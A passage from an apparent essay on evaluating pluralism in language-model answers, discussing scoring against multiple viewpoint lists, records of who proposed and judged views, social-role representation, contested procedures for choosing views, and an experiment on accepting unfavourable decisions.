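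Suppose a second chatbot suggests exemptions, keeping the kerbs, leaving the streets as they are, and reopening them. It scores 0.67, 0.75 and 0.20 on the same lists. Its average is also 0.54, so the two answers would rank equally, although the second is better on two lists and much worse on the planners' list.

Separate scores can also make some disputes unnecessary. If one model beats another on every list, people can accept that ranking without agreeing on which list is right. If the order changes from list to list, as it does here, the ranking depends on a disputed choice of list, and the benchmark's builders should say so.

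The range isn't a margin of error, because nobody drew the three lists at random from all possible lists. It also partly reflects the lists' lengths, since each view is worth 0.33 on the shortest list and 0.20 on the longest. Readers therefore need the lists as well as the scores. A company could still publish only the lists on which its model does well, so outsiders should be able to add their own.

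Wu and Bodhwani similarly recommend that researchers using survey data check, where feasible, whether their conclusions hold under other plausible ways of weighting or grouping respondents. OvertonBench's weighted and unweighted scores provide a limited check of this kind, but both use the same clusters.

### Who proposed each view, and who judged it?

Wu and Bodhwani want a record of who proposed each viewpoint, who judged it and how the researchers handled disagreement among the judges. This record could be short. An entry for the view about kerbs might show that 20 of 30 blind respondents proposed it, that 26 of 40 judges called it defensible, and that it went on the list because the rule required a simple majority. A critic who preferred a two-thirds rule could see that the view had only 65 percent approval, remove it and recalculate the scores.

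Existing benchmarks would fill in this record quite differently:

| Source of the list | Who proposed the views | Who judged them | How the researchers handled disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench | Survey participants | Nobody judged reasonableness | No judgements to reconcile |
| The clinical dilemmas | GPT-5.2, using four values from medical ethics | Physicians | A second physician approved or rejected each case |
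| ValuePrism | GPT-4 | Three crowd workers per entry, for a tenth of the entries | They reported how often all three approved |

Wu and Bodhwani also want every study of pluralism to state its goal, the population it sampled, how it collected people's judgements and the models' answers, and which measure tests its claim. They add that researchers should look for views missing from common model outputs, because even a diverse group of judges can't reveal a view that nobody proposed.

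Disclosure makes a list easier to challenge, but it doesn't make the list fair. For example, a company could accurately record that its own staff proposed and judged every view. Full records can also reveal who participants are. If only 30 blind residents took part, their neighbours might work out who said what, so researchers may have to withhold some details.

### Would social roles avoid the problem?

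Ratto and colleagues propose that models represent social roles instead of listing viewpoints. They define a role by its position in an institution or society, the domain where it matters, its duties, the evidence it can use, its relation to other roles, and when it should defer, object or ask for help. This differs from asking a model to imitate a type of person.

Ratto and colleagues' main example is a patient whose chronic pain is getting worse. The earliest specialist appointment is six weeks away, and the patient can't afford more time off work. A clinical role argues for an earlier reassessment, a patient-advocacy role points out the cost of extra visits, and an institutional role argues for keeping urgent appointments for patients who meet the criteria. The roles respond to one another, and the system then combines their arguments into one recommendation, such as contacting the clinic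 for reassessment through its existing process. They haven't yet tested the idea empirically.

An advantage of using roles is that people may find it easier to agree that the city should hear from a blind resident, a bus driver and a shopkeeper than that each one's opinion is reasonable. Benchmark designers could also ask real bus drivers whether an answer reflects their situation.

But somebody still has to choose the roles, and the example has none for the patient's employer or for a relative who provides care. Adding either could change the recommendation. Two doctors can also disagree about the same patient, so someone would have to decide which views each role may express. Questions such as "Do you believe in God?" don't fit the scheme well, because a person's job or position doesn't determine the answer.

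The proposal also requires a decision that a plain list avoids, about how to weigh competing values. In the example, clinical risk may take priority when there is evidence of potential harm, which is sensible in a hospital. Ratto and colleagues want systems to record why they activated a role, whether anyone contested it, and which claims they excluded and why. Those records would be just as useful for a list of viewpoints.

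### The procedure is contested too

Critics can object that a procedure only moves the disagreement. Each one depends on decisions that someone made before it began:

| Procedure | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|
| Second poll | Who votes, what reasons they read, and how much approval a view needs |
| Panel drawn by lot | Who is eligible, who addresses the panel, and how it votes |
| Due weight | Which sources are reliable |
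| Several lists | Whose lists the builders publish |

These decisions can determine which views are listed. If 55 members of a panel of 100 call creationism a reasonable view, it goes on the list under a majority rule and stays off under a two-thirds rule. A second panel could choose the voting rule, but someone would have to choose a rule for that panel too. Procedures therefore face a problem like the one Estlund raises for definitions of "reasonable" that rely on reasonable people.

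The objection is right that no procedure is completely neutral, but a procedure can be less contested than the views it judges. Creationists and biologists disagree about human origins, but many of them might agree to choose a panel by lot, because neither side can predict who will be on it. Organisers can also fix the voting rule before anyone knows how the members will vote, which makes it much harder to choose a rule to get a particular result. These steps won't satisfy someone who believes that scripture has already settled the question and that no panel should vote on it.

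Publishing several lists probably requires the least agreement in advance, because people who reject one list can still use another. But it never produces a single answer about which views are reasonable.

### Accepting a result you dislike

Defenders of procedures can reply that people often accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. Political scientists call this losers' consent, and elections depend on it. Researchers would have to test whether it extends to a list of reasonable views.

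Fulay and colleagues ran an experiment with 181 people in the United States. Participants voted on three policies, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and the decision always went against them. Before voting, some had given an AI interviewer a 45-minute account of their lives and opinions. Some also explored an interactive map of other participants, where they could hear recordings of people explaining their experiences.

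People who saw the map trusted the decisions 0.71 standard deviations more, although their support for the policies barely changed. They were also more willing to abide by the decisions, but that effect was smaller (0.34) and less certain (p = 0.06). This modestly supports the idea that people can come to trust a decision they still oppose.

However, the map raised trust much less among people who had given an interview. The published estimates imply an increase of only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. In a follow-up interview, one participant said that if a vote went the wrong way, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard." If this explanation is right, people who supply their own views to a benchmark may be particularly unhappy when it leaves those views out.

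The experiment also shows why trust alone isn't enough, since people can trust a process that isn't what it seems. The researchers had fixed every outcome in advance and chose which profiles each person saw so that the map matched the announced result, but participants' trust still rose.

In a direct test, researchers would ask people for their views on contested questions, then tell some of them, truthfully, that a list had left out their view. The researchers would have chosen the list in some cases, and a poll or panel would have chosen it in others. If the excluded people accepted the list much more often when a poll or panel had chosen it, even when they knew exactly how the poll or panel worked, that would be good evidence for using one. The researchers would need to report results separately for people with strong religious or political commitments, because high average acceptance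 could hide rejection by the groups that the list excludes most often.
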